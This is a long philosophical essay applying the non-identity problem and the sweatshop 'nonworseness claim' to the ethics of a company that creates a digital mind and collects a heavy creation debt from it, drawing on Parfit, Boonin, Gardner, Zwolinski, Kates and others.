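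Parfit thought that harm had no moral weight if it left nobody worse off. In his example, Adam can save a woman's life only by doing something that also kills Victor, who is about to die anyway. Parfit concluded that Adam should save her. Woollard replies that Adam should not kill Victor just to spare the woman a scraped knee, so the harm must count for something. It counts for less than it would if Victor were going to survive, because then it would be wrong for Adam to kill him even as a side effect of saving two people. Woollard concludes that it is wrong to ignore harm that leaves nobody worse off, but that benefits to others can justify it more easily than other harm.

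This seems right about Adam, but applying it directly to the company has an odd result. If we simply weigh the company's gain against the harm to the mind, the harsh terms are easier to justify in the cheap version, where the company gains most and needs them least. This is probably because Woollard's point concerns harm that is a necessary side effect of doing good. Adam does not use Victor's death to save the woman, but the company's gain is the money it takes from the mind.

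On Shiffrin's account, as quoted in Gardner's *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, harms are conditions that produce "a significant chasm or conflict between one's will and one's experience", or between one's will and one's life or circumstances. A mind that wants to study or rest, but has to keep working to hand over 19 of every 20 it earns, fits this description, and the company put it in that position. But on this account, the company could remove the harm by changing the mind's will. If it built a mind that wanted nothing more than to repay its maker, there would be no conflict, though many people would think this made matters worse. Gardner raises a related objection that a dog with cancer can't want to be free of the disease, because it has no concept of cancer, but the disease still harms it.

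Harman says in *Harming as Causing Harm* that an event harms someone if it causes them pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Debt and poverty are not on this list, so whether the company has harmed the mind depends on how the payments affect it. If they cause exhaustion or constant worry, the company has harmed it. If the mind lives cheerfully on 1 a year, the list does not settle the question, because Harman does not claim that it covers every kind of harm.

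Harman also explains why the good in a person's life often fails to justify the harm that comes with it. Boonin's character Wilma conceives a blind child because she would rather not take pills for two months. She cannot appeal to the value of that child's life, because a sighted child would have enjoyed a similar benefit if she had waited. But when someone is deciding whether to create anyone at all, choosing not to create benefits nobody. Harman calls such choices the hard cases. They include the company's choice between an indebted mind and no mind, so her most effective argument does not apply to it.

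Gardner thinks it is a mistake to define harm as a state that is bad in itself, regardless of the alternative. In one of her examples, a surgeon partly repairs a blind man's retinas and leaves him with dim vision. Dim vision is a bad state and the surgeon caused it, but she hasn't harmed him. In another, a stroke reduces a brilliant physicist's abilities to the average. Average abilities aren't a bad state for most people, but the stroke harmed him. A company could exploit the first example by claiming that it raised the mind from nothing to 10, much as the surgeon raised her patient from blindness to dim sight.

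Gardner's own "existence account" keeps the comparison but changes the baseline. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, sets out her definition before criticising it. A state of affairs is a harm for someone if it meets two conditions:

- it essentially involves something in respect of which they can be intrinsically better or worse off;
- if they existed and the state of affairs did not obtain, they would be better off in that respect.

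An act harms them if it causes such a state of affairs. We therefore compare the indebted mind with the same mind living without the debt, not with its never existing. Money isn't intrinsically good, so the comparison must concern something that money affects, such as how anxious the mind is or how much it enjoys its time. If the mind would do better in these respects with 80 than with 10, the company harms it by creating it with the harsh debt, in both the cheap and costly versions.

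Boonin objects that Gardner's account makes harm far too common. He imagines Mort, who is mortal and who, we assume, would be better off immortal. The account implies that Mort's parents harmed him by conceiving him, and that all other parents harmed their children too. It also implies that Xavier's parents harmed him, because he was born without X-ray vision. In the same way, a mind that earns 20 a year would be better off if it earned 2,000, so creating it would harm it even if the company let it keep all 20.

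Boonin also argues that accepting Gardner's definition of harm would bring us no closer to solving the non-identity problem. Wilma's blind daughter, Pebbles, would have to complain that her mother made her worse off than she would be in a world where she exists and can see, which Wilma could not have brought about. Boonin doesn't think this gives Pebbles any reason for resentment, or any claim to an apology or compensation. Defenders of the non-identity argument can accept Gardner's definition and restate their premise to say that harm wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

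This reply works well for Wilma but less well for the company, which could have created the mind on better terms by signing a different contract. We have granted that the company would not have done so, but Boonin's reply to Pebbles depends on what Wilma could not do. The mind can complain about its debt without also complaining that it doesn't earn 2,000, because nobody could have given it that. If we limit Gardner's comparison to alternatives within the creator's power, it clears Mort's parents but not the company. But the comparison is then very close to Roberts's test of whether the agent could have left the same person better off, and Gardner's definition adds little to it.

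### Which right would the debt violate?

James Woodward published the airline case in 1986 to argue that we can wrong someone by violating their rights, even if we leave them better off. To apply his argument to the company, we need to find a right that the harsh debt violates.

Magnusson defends a right to be born into minimally decent conditions. For children, he takes this to cover at least adequate health, nutrition, shelter and parental care, and protection from neglect and abuse. He derives it from rights we already accept. If every living child is entitled to these things, then creating a child in conditions where they can't have these things wrongs that child. He thinks this right is better motivated than a right to a life that is merely worth living, because that low standard makes sense only to someone who already believes that wronging a person requires making them worse off.

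A digital mind needs no food, but it might have equivalent rights to enough computing time to think properly, protection from abuse and some time off work. Whether the debt violates these rights depends on how well the mind can live on the 1 a year it keeps. If this is too little for a decent life, creating the mind on those terms wrongs it. *Wrongful Life* (2004) makes the similar claim that it is wrong to deliberately create someone whose life would be worth living but below a certain threshold, even if the parents could not have had a better-off child instead. This answers the company's point that its only alternative was to create nothing.

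But a right to decent conditions doesn't depend on who gets the surplus. The mind has 1 a year to live on in both versions, so its right is either satisfied in both or violated in both, depending on whether it can live decently on that amount. This is true even though the company makes a profit of 90 in one version and barely breaks even in the other. Anyone who thinks that the company's profit matters needs a different argument, perhaps one based on the idea of an unfair price.

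The company's situation matters more on Rahul Kumar's account, which Boonin discusses at length. Kumar thinks we have a right to have other people give our vital interests appropriate weight when they decide what to do. Wilma violated this right because she gave too little thought to what "her child" would need. A company that takes 190 when 100 would cover its costs seems to have made a similar mistake. In the costly version, the directors might have thought hard about the mind's interests and found that they could not do much better for it without losing money. Hurley and Weinberg likewise think the care we owe to those we create depends partly on our motives and on whether we could easily have done better for them.

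Boonin questions who could hold Kumar's right. If "Wilma's child" means the child she actually has, Pebbles, then Wilma didn't neglect that child's interests, because she did as well for Pebbles as she could. If it means a role that different children could fill, then Wilma filled that role with a child who would have a harder life, but a role has no interests or feelings and can't have rights. Pebbles might instead have a right to have her mother look after the interests of whoever fills the role, but Boonin finds this contrived. When Sue reads a stranger's emails, she violates that stranger's rights, but not the rights of Bob, a different stranger.

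The objection is serious for Kumar's treatment of Wilma, but the company's case doesn't raise the same difficulty. If the company starts from a saved program, it can know which mind it is about to create, and that mind can hold the right. The company also can't claim that it did the best it could for this mind unless it couldn't afford better terms.

### Creating someone whose rights nobody can fulfil

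Parfit raised a more general doubt about rights in non-identity cases. The 14-year-old could never have given her son a good start in life, so if we can only be required to do what is possible, it is hard to see how she violated his right to one.

Woodward compares creating such a child to making a promise you know you can't keep. Magnusson develops the comparison with the example of a man who promises to help a friend paint a house, knowing that his own heart condition rules out physical work. The man isn't to blame for his condition, but he wrongs his friend by giving him a claim he knows he can't meet. Similarly, parents may not be responsible for the conditions that stop them from fulfilling their child's rights, but they are responsible for creating a child who has those rights.

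The analogy is imperfect because the friend existed before the promise and could have asked somebody else, so relying on it may well have left him worse off. A mind can't rely on anything before it exists. Still, it seems wrong to make such a promise even to someone who never relies on it, so the analogy has some force.

It also doesn't matter that the mind had no rights when the company made its plans. As in Parfit's broken glass case, an act can violate rights that its victim acquires only later. The child in the wood would have existed anyway, whereas the mind will exist only if the company creates it. Magnusson describes possible children, whose existence is also conditional, as contingent future holders of rights. Any mind the company creates will have rights against it, though nobody has a complaint if it creates nothing.

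Bramble, in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that you can't wrong someone by creating them in a wronged state, just as you wouldn't tickle someone by creating them in a tickled state if they would otherwise never exist. But this analogy fits a mind's debt much less well than it fits a congenital disability. A debt is a relation between a debtor and a creditor, and it burdens the mind only because the company goes on collecting. If you created someone in a tickled state and then kept tickling them for ten years, you would have tickled them. Likewise, collecting the debt is something the company does to the mind after creating it.

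The company might compare itself to a surgeon who comes across an unconscious crash victim and amputates his trapped arm to save his life. Cutting off a man's arm without his consent would normally violate his rights, but this man has no legitimate complaint because he would otherwise have died. Magnusson replies that parents, unlike the surgeon, put the person in that position. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who deliberately crashed into the man's car to operate on him. This reply applies especially strongly to the company, which both creates the mind and writes the contract that limits its options. Boonin separately argues that anyone glad to exist would waive a right that stood in the way of their existence, but that argument concerns consent.

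Magnusson's right could also seem unfair to would-be parents. David Wasserman objects that a threshold above a life worth living would condemn people who are poor, or who live in dangerous places, for having any children. Magnusson accepts that some people may be unable to have children permissibly, through no fault of their own, and says that this could be a reason to help them but not to weaken children's rights. Many readers will find this harsh. It is much less harsh when the would-be creator is a company, because losing a line of business is less serious than being unable to have children, which is central to many people's lives.

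### Boonin's case for accepting the conclusion

Boonin thinks that all these solutions fail and that we should accept that Wilma does nothing wrong. He grants that most people find this conclusion implausible, but argues that avoiding it creates worse problems than accepting it. He tests each proposed solution against three requirements. There must be some reason to believe it other than that it condemns Wilma. It must also defeat any weaker version of the premise it rejects that would still lead to the same conclusion. Finally, it must not imply anything even harder to believe than that Wilma acted permissibly.

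Many solutions fail the last requirement in the case of Betty, who would like a child but knows that any child she conceives will be incurably blind. If creating a blind child wrongs the child, then Betty acts wrongly by having one, and Boonin finds that conclusion far less plausible than the claim that Wilma does nothing wrong. The company in the costly version can argue that it is in a similar position to Betty, since any mind it can create without losing money will be heavily in debt.

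Boonin also compares creating lives with saving them. Suppose two children are drowning, you can save only one, and the nearer child is blind. He thinks you may save the nearer child simply because it is more convenient, and that this shows no lack of concern about blindness. If convenience is an acceptable reason for choosing which child to save, it is hard to see why it isn't also acceptable for choosing which child to create.

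These arguments have force, and they show how much someone must give up to condemn Wilma. But Betty gains nothing from her child's blindness, and the rescuer takes nothing from the child he saves. If he claimed 95% of the child's earnings for the next ten years, the fact that the child would otherwise have drowned would not settle whether the rescuer was entitled to the money.

One of Boonin's own examples supports the same conclusion. A police officer steals $5,000 from you when he would otherwise have done $8,000 worth of damage. Boonin says that the officer doesn't harm you, since you end up $3,000 better off than you would have been, but that he acts wrongfully, because he has no right to steal from you. If that is correct, taking someone's money can wrong them without leaving them worse off, and step 4 of the company's defence is false as it stands. The company would then have to show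 that it has a right to the 19 a year, and the mind's lack of a better alternative doesn't show this.

Boonin also considers a limit to his own view, though only as a fallback. He suggests that it might be wrong to donate a kidney to a stranger whose life is barely worth living if you could almost as easily donate it to someone whose life would be far better. A similar principle could condemn creating a mind whose debt leaves its life barely worth living, if the company could easily create a happier one instead. But it would not help a mind whose creator could not have made a happier one.

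### The creator's character

Bramble agrees with Boonin that Wilma doesn't wrong her child, but thinks she acts wrongly anyway because of the kind of person her choice reveals her to be. To support this, he imagines a case in which Wilma tries to conceive at once but, by a fluke, fails. Her attempt seems just as wrong, although there is no child she could have harmed or wronged. Her reasons are the same in both cases, so he thinks they must explain why she acts wrongly.

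Bramble also considers a version of Wilma who isn't selfish. She is happy to take the pills for her child's sake until a trainee doctor who has studied population ethics explains that waiting would only produce a different child. Delighted, she decides to conceive immediately. Bramble finds her emotionally cold, because a normal person would still mind the thought of their child having a serious disability. Such coldness cuts people off from close relationships and great art, and because feelings are contagious, it can spread to others and make their lives worse too.

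Suppose a board of directors is about to approve the milder terms when its lawyer explains the non-identity defence, and the directors cheerfully switch to the harsh terms. There is something chilling about them, and Bramble's view explains this reaction well. But it finds the wrong in what the directors' attitude reveals about them and how it might affect other people, which leaves the mind with no complaint. The view also has trouble with a board that agonises over the decision, feels dreadful, and then takes 19 a year anyway. The mind is left with 10 either way, and it's hard to believe that the directors' distress could make the terms acceptable.

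The failed attempt is weaker evidence than Bramble suggests. A thief who breaks into a safe and finds it empty has done something wrong, though he has taken nothing. We would normally explain this by his having tried to do something that wrongs people when it succeeds. Someone who thinks the company would have wronged the mind if the program had started as planned can explain the failed attempt in the same way.

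Boonin makes a different objection, that a bad motive doesn't always make an act wrong. A father might donate a kidney to his dying daughter only because he fears his wife will be angry if he refuses. His daughter could reasonably complain about his lack of concern for her, but it was not wrong of him to donate the kidney. Boonin adds that we can imagine a Wilma without the bad motive, who conceives now because she has read his book and found it convincing.

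### An experiment with the dictator game

Boonin's argument depends partly on how implausible we find his conclusion, and researchers have studied how other people react to cases like these. In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) used the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger. They tested whether people are less generous when their own choice determines who the stranger is. They were looking for what Parfit called the No-Difference view, that it makes no moral difference whether an act affects the same people or determines who they will be.

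An earlier experiment by Kopec and Bruner (2022) had suggested that people do see a difference. Each dictator had a dollar and eleven potential recipients, each matched with a different gift, from nothing to a dollar in steps of ten cents. If a dictator chose to give 10 cents, it went to the person matched with that amount, and the others got nothing and never heard about the game. That recipient could not have received more, because a larger gift would have gone to somebody else. Dictators gave 15.5% of their money on average, compared with 23.4% in the ordinary game, and 45% gave nothing, compared with 32%.

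Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota suspected this happened because there were more potential recipients. People tend to be less generous when there are many others they might help, and a dictator can't share equally with eleven people by giving money to one of them. They therefore added a third version, which also had eleven potential recipients, but in which one was picked at random after the dictator chose an amount. Any further drop in giving in Kopec and Bruner's version would then have to come from the link between the amount and the recipient.

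They recruited 841 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 823 after removing those who didn't finish or failed attention checks. Everyone played all three versions in random order, and one of their decisions, chosen at random, was carried out with real money.

In their first decision, people gave an average of 28.6%, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions of the game. People who began with the version that tied each amount to a different recipient gave an estimated 2.7 cents more than those who began with the ordinary game. The standard error of 2.2 cents implies a range from roughly 1.6 cents less to 7 cents more, which excludes a drop as large as the nearly 8 cents that Kopec and Bruner found.

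In a comparison of all three decisions by the same people, giving fell slightly in both versions with eleven recipients, by 1.1 cents when the recipient was picked at random and by 1.4 cents when the dictator's choice determined the recipient. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the participants gave the same amount every time.

The averages may hide a minority who care whether their own choice or chance determines the recipient. About 12% of participants gave less when their choice determined the recipient than when chance did. Equal splits also fell by 6.9 percentage points when choice determined the recipient and by 4.4 when chance did, a statistically significant difference.

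The researchers also asked whether we harm future generations by using up natural resources, even if conserving those resources would have led to different people being born. Most participants said we do. After reading a summary of the non-identity problem, they were even more likely to say we can harm future people. But their answers didn't correlate with how they had played the game, so the two parts of the study may not have measured the same thing.

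Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota interpret their results as evidence that most non-philosophers hold the No-Difference view, but they don't claim to have settled the moral question. They acknowledge that the game differs from creating someone, since all eleven recipients already existed. The game also measures how generously people share a windfall, whereas the company takes money that the mind has earned. And someone could hold the No-Difference view because they think the outcome is worse, without thinking that anyone in it has a complaint.

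The answers about future generations count more strongly against Boonin's suggestion that people condemn choices like Wilma's out of habit. These participants had just read a summary of the non-identity problem, and most still said that we can harm future people. But they spent only about six minutes on the whole survey, which isn't long to reconsider a lifelong habit.

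## The same argument about sweatshops: better than nothing, so not wrong

An essay in Noema describes Qaifa, a 20-year-old single mother in rural Bangladesh who struggles to provide the basics for her two children by subsistence farming. When a garment factory opens near Dhaka, she eagerly applies. The job has long hours, low pay and poor conditions, but the company tells her the truth about it and pays what it promised. Her family ends up a little better off. If the company had built the factory in the United States instead, Qaifa would have gained nothing, and few people would have accused the company of wronging her.

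So it seems odd to say the company wronged her by giving her a job she wanted. A company that creates an indebted mind could make the same point, since it had no duty to create anyone and the mind gained something from being created. Philosophers have argued about the sweatshop case since the 1990s, but not all of their replies apply to a mind that would otherwise never have existed.

### Wertheimer's nonworseness claim

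The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named this argument the nonworseness claim. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes the original passage, in which someone accused of making an unfair deal defends himself. He says that he had a right not to deal with the other person at all, and that she is better off with the deal than without it. He concludes that the deal can't be morally worse than no deal, and that if it isn't worse than something he had a right to do, it can't be seriously wrong.

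Wertheimer wrote this speech for the accused but did not accept it himself. *Which is Worse*, a post on the libertarian philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes one of his counterexamples. A man would do nothing wrong by declining to marry the woman he is dating. He proposes, but only on unfair terms for her regarding money, childcare and housework, and she would rather accept them than not marry him. Wertheimer thought it reasonable to say that marrying her on those terms is worse than not marrying her.

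The nonworseness claim is narrower than the principle that any consensual deal that benefits both sides is permissible. *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes 2013) describes a case where that principle fails. A woman falls off a cruise ship, and a passenger offers to throw her a life preserver if she signs over 75% of her future earnings. She agrees, and both gain. But he had no right to let her drown, so her preferring his terms to drowning doesn't excuse them. The nonworseness claim doesn't excuse them either, because it applies only when refusing to deal is permissible.

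Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out how the claim leads from "not worse" to "not wrong":

1. It is permissible for A not to deal with B.
2. A consensual deal that benefits them both is not morally worse than no deal.
3. An option that is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible.
4. So A may deal with B on any terms that B accepts and that benefit them both.

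The word "any" makes this a very strong conclusion. It implies that if Qaifa would accept a wage that left her one cent a day better off than farming, the company may pay her that wage, however large its profits.

*The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds* reproduces two more precise versions of the claim from Berkey's *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019). Both apply when it is permissible for A not to deal with B. Under the first, a consensual deal that benefits them both cannot be wrongful exploitation. Under the second, such a deal cannot wrong B and only B.

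Berkey rejects the first version and defends the second. In one of his examples, a man has one dose of a drug that cost him $10, and ten people will die without it. He offers it to any of them in return for 90% of everything she earns for the rest of her life. All ten beg to be chosen, and he picks one. He clearly exploits her, even though he didn't have to deal with her in particular and could permissibly have given the dose to any of the others. This is a problem for the first version. The example doesn't refute the second because, Berkey argues, the man wrongs all ten people. He owed it to each of them to provide the dose to somebody at a reasonable price, and the nine he left to die have at least as strong a complaint as the woman he saved.

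The second version is the bigger threat to an indebted mind's complaint. Berkey can defend it and still condemn sweatshops, because he thinks that companies also wrong the poor people they don't hire. But when a company creates a mind, it can't wrong the minds it didn't create, since they never existed. If the harsh terms wrong no one else, the second version implies that they don't wrong the mind either. This is strange, because the second version would no longer rule out the mind's complaint if the terms also wronged some human workers, and it's hard to see why the complaint should depend on there being another victim.

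Both versions also require consent, which the mind couldn't give before it existed. The company might drop that requirement and argue only that everyone gained. Faraci considers a version of the nonworseness claim without the consent condition and points out that it would permit even coerced deals. If the company used that version to answer a complaint about lack of consent, it would be assuming what is in dispute. As it stands, then, the sweatshop owner's principle doesn't cover creation debt. The company could argue that something else can take the place of consent, which leaves the question of how far the principle would then help.

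### Three beliefs that conflict with the claim

Most critics of sweatshops hold three beliefs about cases like Qaifa's:

- The company would do nothing wrong by not hiring her.
- She agrees to the job, and it is better for her than not being hired.
- The company wrongs her by hiring her on such poor terms.

These three beliefs are consistent with one another but not with the nonworseness claim. Defenders of sweatshops give up the belief that the company wrongs the worker. Some critics instead deny that the company may refuse to hire her, and others keep all three beliefs and reject the nonworseness claim. One could also question whether the job benefits her, which is partly a matter of evidence.

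We can state the same beliefs about an indebted mind: the company may decline to create it, its life is worth living, and the harsh terms wrong it. All three apply equally to the cheap and costly versions of the company case.

### Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops

Matt Zwolinski turned the claim into a defence of sweatshops in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), where he tried to build an argument that people with very different moral theories could accept. Most of us do little or nothing for poor workers abroad, and we don't usually think this is wrong. A sweatshop gives some of those workers a better job than they could otherwise get. To condemn the sweatshop but not ourselves, we need what Wertheimer called an interaction principle, which gives us special responsibilities towards people just because we deal with them in ways that benefit them. Zwolinski found several such principles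 unconvincing and left it to the critics to supply a better one.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians compares two equally greedy firms. One employs workers at home, while the other hires very poor workers abroad and makes them significantly better off. If the trouble with sweatshops is that they do too little for the poor, the firm that hires at home is even guiltier, because it does nothing for them. Zwolinski concludes that we may have been too harsh on exploitation or too easy on neglect, and he leaves both possibilities open.

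Faraci traces how defenders of sweatshops came to make stronger claims. In 2007, Zwolinski's practical conclusion was that outsiders shouldn't do things that would probably make workers lose their jobs, which is compatible with the employer wronging them. A year later, in an article about price gouging, he argued that it seems unfair to impose extra duties on someone who is already doing more than morality requires. By 2012, he and the economist Benjamin Powell had argued that even if hiring someone creates new duties, the worker can waive them to get the job.

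Zwolinski is inclined to accept the nonworseness claim along with its odd consequences. He admits that his intuition about Wertheimer's marriage case conflicts with the claim, but he suspects that our reaction depends on something special about marriage, or on how little we learn about the woman's life without the man.

The creator of a digital mind could claim to be more generous than a rival that creates nobody. But this comparison embarrasses the rival much less than the sweatshop comparison embarrasses a firm that keeps its factories at home, because the rival has neglected no one. The firm leaves real people in poverty, and readers tempted to condemn sweatshops may have to admit that they have neglected the same people. The argument also gives the creator too much freedom. As long as the mind's life remains worth living, the creator may take 190 of the mind's 200, whether this brings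 a profit of 90 or 5, and may even take 199.

Zwolinski's defence excludes employers who helped to make their workers desperate, for instance by colluding with a government to drive farmers off their land and then offering them jobs. He excludes them because their workers may be worse off overall as a result of what the employer did. A company that creates a mind in debt is responsible for the mind's needs, lack of savings and debt. But the mind had no earlier, better situation for the company to take away, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply to the act of creating it.

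The limit does apply to what the company does later. If the company stopped other firms from hiring the mind and then offered it a contract slightly better than idleness, it would be in the same position as the employer who drove the farmers off their land.

### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

The defence of sweatshops depends on the jobs benefiting the people who take them. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops*, Zwolinski argues that these jobs are very often the best option workers have, and that we know this partly because workers accept them so eagerly. That is reasonable evidence, since people usually know more about their own prospects than philosophers do. But they can misjudge a job before trying it, or take it because something has gone wrong and they need money at once.

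In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon tested the benefits with a randomised trial at five Ethiopian firms. Such firms typically have many more applicants than jobs, according to *Ethiopia*, a project page from CDEP, a development economics centre at Columbia University. The researchers could therefore assign people at random without reducing the number of jobs. One group received a job offer, another received business training and a $300 grant, and a control group received neither.

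The factory jobs offered more and steadier hours than the applicants' other work, but the wages were low and the conditions risky. Most people who took the jobs quit within months. A year later, applicants who had been offered one were no more likely to be employed than the control group and had no higher incomes, but their time in the factory had significantly increased health problems. The grant and training, by contrast, raised earnings by 33%. Blattman and Dercon found that people mostly took the factory work to cope with a setback.

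In a follow-up with Simon Franklin, they found that almost all of these differences had disappeared after five years. The gains from the grant had faded as people gave up their businesses, and the damage to health also appeared temporary.

These results are evidence against assuming that eager applicants will gain from a job, at least beyond the first few months. They don't show that taking the job was a mistake, since it may have been the best way to get through a bad month, and those who quit could look for something better. The trial measured the average effect of a job offer at five firms in one country, so some workers may have gained a great deal. The results also don't refute the nonworseness claim, which concerns only deals that benefit the worker, but they suggest that it may apply to fewer real sweatshops than its defenders suppose.

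Factory workers quit at a high rate. A worker who finds that the job is making her ill can leave, which limits how badly a mistaken choice can turn out. A mind with a creation debt keeps the debt even if it can change jobs, so if the company has overestimated how good the mind's life will be, the mind can't correct the error by quitting.

No one could run a similar trial on the benefit of being created, because there would be no control group. The evidence would have to come from facts about existing minds, such as their health, their moods and whether they say they are glad to be alive. It would apply equally to both versions of the company case, since the mind does the same work and keeps the same 10 in each. If such lives turned out not to be worth living, the defence would fail in both versions, whatever the company's costs.

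### Was the company free to refuse?

One can keep the nonworseness claim and still condemn sweatshops by denying that rich companies may ignore the global poor. Berkey takes this position in his article on structural injustice, and the Noema essay defends it too. The essay argues that wealthy companies can help at a reasonable cost, that potential workers in poor countries are much worse off than those in rich ones, and that the companies often profit from the injustices that keep these workers poor. Many companies should therefore hire people like Qaifa and offer them better terms than sweatshops usually do.

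The essay illustrates the problem with the more common view through a chief executive who asks a philosopher where to build a factory. Most critics of sweatshops would have to tell her that she may build it in the United States and employ people who are already well off, but that she must not build it in Bangladesh unless she is willing to pay well above the local rate. If the critics object out of concern for people like Qaifa, it is strange that their advice leaves her on the farm.

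The philosopher Joe Horton argues for a similar duty from a principle quoted in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022). The principle is that you must save someone from serious harm if you can do so without anyone having to give anything up and without breaking any other moral rule. Horton thinks companies can do this by hiring poor workers and spending the profits on better wages and conditions, until spending more would leave the company worse off than if it had never hired them.

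This may be the best answer in Qaifa's case, but it doesn't work for the indebted mind. Horton's principle requires us to spare people harm, and never being created harms nobody. In the cheap version, the company could create the mind on the milder terms and still make 20, so creating it would cost nothing overall. Even so, few people believe that a company wrongs anyone by not creating such a mind. In the costly version, the company would lose 65 on the milder terms, so a duty to create the mind on those terms is even less plausible. Someone who thinks we have strong reasons to create happy lives might disagree, but those would be reasons to make the world better, and they wouldn't give a complaint to a mind that never existed.

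The answer becomes useful once the mind is running. Suppose the company threatens to switch it off unless it agrees to pay 19.50 a year instead of 19. The mind would rather pay than die, so the new deal is better for it than being switched off. But if the company has no right to switch it off, the company is like the passenger holding the life preserver, and the nonworseness claim does not protect it. This is true in both versions, because the mind earns enough to cover its own running costs, so keeping it alive costs the company nothing.

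### A duty of fairness that depends on dealing

Kates accepts that companies may refuse to hire anyone in a poor country, but he rejects the nonworseness claim. He thinks employers have a conditional duty, one that binds them only if they choose to act. A company doesn't have to hire Qaifa, but if it does, it has to pay her fairly.

He explains this by comparing two ways of making a cake. In one, a man bakes the cake alone and offers his neighbour a slice. She can't complain that the slice is small, because the cake is his. In the other, he has an oven and ingredients but can't bake, so he asks her to bake the cake. He was free to choose another baker, but once she has made the cake with him, it belongs to both of them, and he is no longer entitled to decide alone how much she gets.

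Kates thinks defenders of sweatshops confuse these situations when they describe employers as "helping" their workers. Wages come out of what the owner and the workers produce together, so they aren't a gift. The owner may point out that there would have been nothing to share if he hadn't hired the worker, but she can reply that the same would be true if she hadn't done the work.

Faraci uses the same idea to answer Zwolinski's worry that conditional duties punish generosity. The employer's duty comes from a value other than helping people. When he goes into business with someone, they face a question about how to divide the proceeds that didn't arise when they had nothing to do with each other. By contrast, it would be bizarre to say that you needn't give to charity, but that if you give anything, you must give 10% of your income. If helping people is the only relevant value, it is hard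 to see why helping a little should oblige you to help more.

The cake example is more complicated if the company made the baker as well as supplying the oven. The company can argue that it also created the mind's skills, so the two contributions aren't symmetrical. This gives the company a reason to ask for its money back, but it doesn't mean the company owns everything the mind earns. Parents also create and train their children, and we don't think they own everything their children later earn.

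Many people believe that parents owe their children a good deal even though they were free not to have any, which looks like a clear case of a conditional duty. Kates doesn't rely on this example in the sweatshop debate, because Zwolinski and Powell can accept that family ties create special obligations and deny that employment does. That reply is much less convincing when a company creates a mind. Like a parent, the company has brought into existence someone with needs and interests who had no say in it, and it has also arranged to profit from that person's earnings.

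The conditional duty allows the company to create nothing in either version of the case. But if the company creates a mind, it must leave that mind a fair share of the surplus that remains after the cost of creation. The company takes nine tenths of this surplus in the cheap version but only a third in the costly one. Whether either split is fair depends on what makes terms unfair, which Kates largely leaves open. But the size of the company's share at least matters under the conditional duty, while it is irrelevant under the nonworseness claim.

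Zwolinski and Powell would answer that Qaifa can waive the duty. If she would rather have the job without a fair wage than have no job, they find it implausible that she can't release the company from paying one. Faraci compares this to owing someone $100 and offering only $50. They may take the $50 because they can't get the rest, but you still owe them the other $50. The comparison works only if the company owed Qaifa a fair wage to begin with, which Zwolinski and Powell accept for the sake of argument when they say she can waive the duty. Kates adds that workers who waive it may weaken the bargaining position of others who are holding out for a fair wage. In the digital mind's case, the company had no waiver to rely on when it set the terms.

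### Horton's two children

The nonworseness claim assumes that an option is permissible if it is no worse than another permissible option. A case from Horton, described by Theron Pummer in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, challenges this assumption. Two children will die unless you intervene. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice.

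It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a lot to ask. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you could have saved the other without giving up anything more. Yet saving one is surely better than saving neither. If these judgments are correct, an act can be wrong even though it is better than a permissible alternative.

Horton noticed that this combination leads to awkward advice. Suppose you dislike one of the children and have firmly decided not to save both, but you are still willing to lose your arms to save the other. Of the two options you are considering, doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, so it seems you ought to do nothing. But it can't be right to tell someone willing to make that sacrifice that she should let both children die.

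Pummer answers that saving only one child is wrong but can still be conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given what you aren't going to do. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you won't save both, you may save one. This avoids the awkward advice to save neither child if you won't save both, but it doesn't excuse saving only one. The child you left behind died because of your dislike, and you can't defend that by saying you could have stayed at home.

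The company most resembles this rescuer when its harshness gains it nothing. Suppose it could give the mind a pleasant or a frightening working environment at the same cost, and it carelessly leaves the setting on frightening. It didn't have to create the mind, and the mind's life may still be worth living, but in both versions this looks wrong for the same reason as saving only one child.

The debt differs from Horton's rescue case because milder terms would cost the company money. In the cheap version, the company would still make a profit, so it can't say that treating the mind better requires a sacrifice. In the costly version, the company would make a loss, so it has a reason against milder terms that the rescuer doesn't have against saving the second child. Horton's case therefore supports the mind's complaint much better in the cheap version.

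The advice is also far less awkward to give to creators. If the directors have ruled out the milder terms and we tell them to create nothing instead, no child dies and no Qaifa goes back to the farm. Someone who believes that existing can be a benefit may regret that a worthwhile life won't be lived, but nobody has to live with the consequences of our advice. Much of the nonworseness claim's appeal comes from imagining people who would be worse off without the deal, and there are no such people in the company case.

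In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz proposes one solution for both the rescue and the sweatshop, but says Horton doesn't think one solution fits both. Horton's position makes sense given his view that we must help when doing so requires no sacrifice. The rescuer may refuse because she would lose her arms, whereas a company that would profit from hiring the poor has no similar excuse. Creating a digital mind fits neither case exactly. A company may refuse to create one even when doing so would require no sacrifice, because there is nobody it would be failing to help.

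### Faraci on theory-neutrality

Defenders of sweatshops have presented the nonworseness claim as something that people with very different moral views should accept. But Faraci argues that anyone who believes it must already hold a particular view about what matters morally. He doesn't try to prove that the claim is false.

He thinks much of its plausibility comes from an ambiguity in "morally worse", which can describe an outcome or an act. It may well be a better outcome for Qaifa to have an unfair job than to stay in poverty, but it doesn't follow that hiring her unfairly is no more wrong than leaving her alone. To draw that conclusion, we need to assume that acts are wrong only when they produce worse outcomes, which many moral theories deny.

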